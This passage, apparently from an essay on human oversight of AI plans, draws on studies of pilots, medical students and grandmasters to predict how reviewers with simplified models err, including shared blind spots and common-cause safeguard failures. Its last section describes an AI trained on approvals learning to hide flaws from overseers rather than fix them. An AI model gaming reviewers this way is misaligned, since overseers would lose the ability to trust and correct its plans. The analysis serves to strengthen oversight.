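| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 13 correct moves out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 afterwards. The fourth grandmaster improved by one move.

The results suggest that experts can learn something useful from a system that plans better than they do. But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how much the grandmasters would have improved by attempting the first positions without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The second set of positions may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned, more generally, that the right answer in this experiment was usually a move that looked odd. One of them described one of AlphaZero's plans as "not natural".

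In the final stage, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played a different one. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players may have fallen back on familiar strategies even though they had learned the new idea, which is what one would expect if people keep old ideas alongside new ones. One grandmaster failed to apply the idea of giving up material to gain space, and rejected the right move because the opponent could keep an extra pawn.

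Schut and colleagues speculate that human players are biased by the principles they learn, such as the beginner's rules to control the centre, bring out the pieces and get the king to safety. AlphaZero never learned these rules and breaks them freely. The bias sounds like a simplification that has lasted to grandmaster level, but the rules are also good ones, and grandmasters would lose many games without them.

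Three gaps make it hard to apply the study to overseers. The researchers did not test the grandmasters again after a delay, so the new ideas may have faded within days. They chose positions in which each idea applied, so they could not test whether a grandmaster would now use it where it was wrong. And because they discarded any idea that another program could not learn, the study provides little evidence about the parts of AlphaZero's play that are hardest to teach. A simplified plan model would probably also omit the parts that are hardest to teach, since trainers can include only what they can explain.

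### Where plan reviewers are likely to go wrong

Studies of pilots and students suggest six predictions about overseers who learn a simplified plan model. None of these studies tested the predictions on people reviewing an AI system's plans, and the evidence is much better for some predictions than for others.

The best-supported prediction is that overseers will look more competent than they are if they are tested on tasks that resemble their training. Before flying the 737-300 with passengers, pilots had to pass a four-hour simulator check on tasks such as entering a flight plan and setting up a holding pattern. These are the tasks most pilots in Sarter and Woods's experiment could do. In Jacobson and Spiro's experiments, likewise, the group that remembered more facts did worse on new material. Supporters of all three views could accept this prediction, because it holds whether the simple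 model created a false belief or just left a gap.

Pilots could be poor judges of their own competence too. After the simulated flight, one said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) explain in *Behind Human Error* that this can happen because people who know a few reliable methods can avoid the parts of a system they do not understand, and the cases that would expose their ignorance are rare. An overseer who has approved hundreds of ordinary plans without trouble has learned very little about their own ability to review an unusual one.

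Overseers will probably also judge the steps of a plan one at a time and miss how they interact. Feltovich and colleagues found medical students treating a whole as the sum of its parts in this way. Woods and colleagues describe a qualified anaesthetist who seems to have done the same with a patient who had a weak heart. The anaesthetist treated the patient's low oxygen and high blood pressure, and each treatment made sense by itself. But uncontrolled diabetes and a diuretic had left the patient short of fluid, which is probably why the blood pressure fell much further than intended. A senior colleague complained that the treatment "adds up to no logic whatsoever". The patient survived but had a heart attack at some point before or during the operation.

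The anaesthetist could explain afterwards how the diabetes, the diuretic and the loss of fluid were related, so this may have been inert knowledge. Woods and colleagues also describe a flight simulation in which the less effective crews paid too little attention to how several problems affected one another, even though written procedures covered each problem separately. Reviewers with a checklist for each step of an AI plan could likewise miss how problems in different steps affect one another.

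This prediction should apply well to plans whose steps affect one another, but hardly at all to plans with independent steps. White and Frederiksen would disagree that simplification makes the error inevitable. They could start trainees on a model with only two interacting steps and add more steps later.

It is less certain that overseers will forget warnings about the limits of their model. The Illinois researchers had no controlled evidence that such warnings fade, and Mason and Geller's refutations held up well for two weeks. Overseers may be more likely to remember a warning but fail to apply it. Someone who has learned that "some tests affect the live system" still has to work out that a plan can do irreversible harm before the step where the AI asks for permission. A trainer could state that consequence. People who favour simple first models would expect this to solve most of the problem,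 while those who think old ideas survive would expect it to help most when the overseer has time to think.

Overseers may also explain away evidence that a plan is unsafe. Woods and colleagues describe a device that controlled the flow of a drug for lowering blood pressure during heart surgery. Someone opened a closed valve, and the drug began to pour into the patient in a continuous stream. The device detected flow by counting drops, so it kept sounding its alarm that nothing was flowing. The anaesthetists saw the blood pressure fall and switched the device off, but the drug kept flowing. They believed the device could not deliver anything while it was off, so they looked elsewhere for the cause of the low blood pressure until the bag was nearly empty.

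An overseer could similarly dismiss a strange step because "the system always tests first". If the system can explain its own plans, it may supply a plausible reason for the step, so the overseer doesn't have to invent one. Surprise made Mason and Geller's readers more likely to give up a misconception, which is some evidence against this prediction, but those readers had the correct account in front of them, and an overseer usually doesn't.

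The prediction that old errors return under time pressure has the weakest support. It rests on the timing experiments, which mostly tested everyday ideas rather than taught ones, and neither of the other two views gives time pressure this role.

Simple models can even be an advantage when time is short. Woods and colleagues cite research by Payne and others in which simplified methods of choosing between options gave more correct choices under time pressure than more thorough ones. An overseer in a hurry might not finish applying the full model. An organisation can often avoid this problem by letting overseers postpone a decision, which a pilot on the runway cannot do. Postponing will be hardest when something has already gone wrong and the AI system is proposing a repair. Woods and Sarter point out that people have more information to deal with at such times.

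### Adding more reviewers

Organisations often ask several people to approve an important decision, which works well if those people make different mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 per cent of bad plans. If their misses are independent, three reviewers will all miss the same plan only once in 1,000 bad plans. If they learned the same model and it leads them all to miss the same plans, the three together will miss 1 in 10, as many as one reviewer would alone.

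Reviewers with the same training will probably make many of the same mistakes, but not every reviewer will make them. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, 16 of 20 pilots left out the same step, and most of the medical students with a wrong explanation of heart failure had the same wrong explanation. But some people in both groups got it right. For the hardest event in the survey by Mauro and colleagues, 61 per cent of pilots had no acceptable explanation. Three pilots chosen at random would all lack one about 23 per cent of the time (0.61 × 0.61 × 0.61), which is still a high rate of failure but much lower than the rate for one pilot.

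The claim that extra reviewers help little is too strong unless training makes people very uniform. Colleagues who took the same course from the same instructor are likely to be more alike than pilots chosen at random. The one reviewer who sees the problem also has to persuade the others. A reviewer who learned a different model, such as an engineer who knows how such systems break down, would probably help more than a third graduate of the same course. Supporters of the three views would have little reason to dispute this, though those who favor entrenchment would expect shared errors to last longest.

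### An illustration with two safeguards

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system proposes to reorganise a company's customer records. The plan has two safeguards: an automatic check that stops the work if records start to disappear, and a backup for restoring them. Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100. The company will accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 of losing the records.

The overseers have learned to treat safeguards as independent and to multiply the safeguards' probabilities of failure. They calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance that both safeguards will fail together, and approve the plan.

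But suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures have a cause in common, such as a fault in a storage service on which both depend. If *p* is the chance that a given safeguard fails and *c* is the chance that the shared cause disables both, the chance that they fail together is roughly

*P* = *c* + (*p* − *c*)².

Here *p* is 0.01 and *c* is a fifth of that, 0.002. The probability that the safeguards fail together is therefore 0.002 + 0.008² = 0.002064, or about 1 in 485. This is more than 20 times the probability the overseers calculated, and twice what the company will accept.

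Even if only 1 in 100 of each safeguard's failures had a shared cause, the two safeguards would fail together about twice as often as the simple model predicts. Adding safeguards does not solve the problem if the same cause can disable them all. If a fifth of failures had a shared cause, a third safeguard would reduce the risk only from 1 in 485 to 1 in 500, but the overseers would think the risk was 1 in a million.

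An overseer might approve this plan through ignorance, inert knowledge or a misconception. To find out which, a trainer could ask, "Could anything make both safeguards fail at once?" An overseer who immediately names the storage service had the knowledge but did not use it. One who cannot think of anything may not know how backups work. One who insists that two separate safeguards cannot fail at once has a misconception, and is likely to make the same mistake with other plans.

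The full formula could also make a better first lesson, since it reduces to the simple rule of multiplying the two chances when *c* is zero. A trainer could include *c* from the beginning and set it to zero in the early exercises, as a teacher could do with acceleration in the equation for blood flow. Overseers would then have to decide each time that nothing was shared. Clement and the Illinois researchers would disagree about whether this would prevent the error.

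### How overseers differ from students

The medical students had to explain why hearts fail, but an overseer may only need to recognise that a plan is bad, which could be much easier. The anaesthetists with the faulty drug device gave the right drugs to raise the patient's blood pressure even though they did not work out in time why it was falling, and the patient came to no harm.

They could do this because they could see the blood pressure. Woods and Sarter found that pilots, too, usually discover a misunderstanding when the aircraft does something unexpected, and seldom from the displays beforehand. A person who reviews a plan before anyone carries it out can't see its effects. An organisation could show the reviewer some of those effects by running the plan on a copy of its systems first, or by asking for approval again after each stage.

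Overseers can also reject any plan that does not fit their simple model. The model's omissions would then do less harm, because an unfamiliar plan would not get through. But the best plans may be unfamiliar. A reviewer who rejected every move that looked unnatural would have rejected many of AlphaZero's best ones. The rule also fails when a dangerous plan looks ordinary, as the plan with two safeguards does.

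AI tutors could make training better than anything the medical students had. The Illinois researchers needed about two hours to examine one student's understanding of one concept. An AI tutor could question every overseer regularly, predict their answers from a suspected misconception and choose new cases to test the prediction. It could also provide the varied practice that Spiro and Jacobson found useful, at little extra cost. But a tutor can test only for errors that it or somebody else has thought of. If it relies on the same simplified model as the course, it will mark that model's mistakes as correct.

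Computers can check some kinds of AI work. If an AI system writes a mathematical proof in a language designed for machine checking, a computer can check every step, and reviewers do not need a simplified model of how the system found the proof. They still have to confirm that it proves the statement they wanted proved, but that is a far smaller job.

Parts of many plans allow this kind of checking. For example, a computer might be able to prove that a program never deletes a record. But someone has to state the requirement exactly first, which is much harder for requirements like treating customers fairly or leaving a system easy to repair. Overseers don't need to understand the parts of a plan that a computer can check, so they can spend their time on the rest, which will tend to be the hardest parts to define.

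An overseer's job is also harder because developers keep changing AI systems, whereas the heart that medical students study in their first year is the same one they meet on the wards. Even minor changes caused trouble for pilots. During Sarter and Woods's survey, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight software, and pilots sent in 54 reports of the system rejecting what they had typed, often because the versions required different formats. A plan model that someone learns this year may describe a system that nobody uses next year.

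### Plans that win approval

Unlike a heart, an AI system can change to suit what its reviewers believe about it. If developers train it partly on whether overseers approve its plans, the training will favour whatever leads to approval. Overseers who count safeguards will approve plans with more of them, so the system may come to propose plans with many safeguards, whether or not those safeguards share a weakness. This can happen without the system intending to deceive anyone, as long as overseers more often approve plans that look good under the simple model.

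The effect could be hard to see. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system proposes 1,000 plans, of which 100 have serious flaws. Using their model, the overseers spot and reject 90 of the flawed plans. They approve the other 910 plans, including 10 bad ones, so about 1 per cent of approved plans are bad. Training then removes the flaws that led to rejection. If all 90 rejected plans become sound, 10 of 1,000 approved plans will be bad, which is still 1 per cent. But if 45 of them become sound and the other 45 acquire flaws that the model does not reveal, 55 of 1,000 will be bad. The overseers approve every plan in both cases, so their records look equally good.

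We don't yet know how often training would hide flaws instead of removing them. The studies of students, pilots and grandmasters cannot answer this, because nothing those people judged was learning from their judgements. It probably depends on whether hiding or removing flaws is easier for the system. People who favour simple first models could reply that overseers should keep revising their model as the system changes, as students do in a good course. That would help, provided the overseers found out which approved plans were bad. The organisation could have specialists examine a random sample of approved plans, using slower methods that the overseers do not use. It would have to keep the specialists' verdicts out of the training, or the system might learn to satisfy the specialists too.
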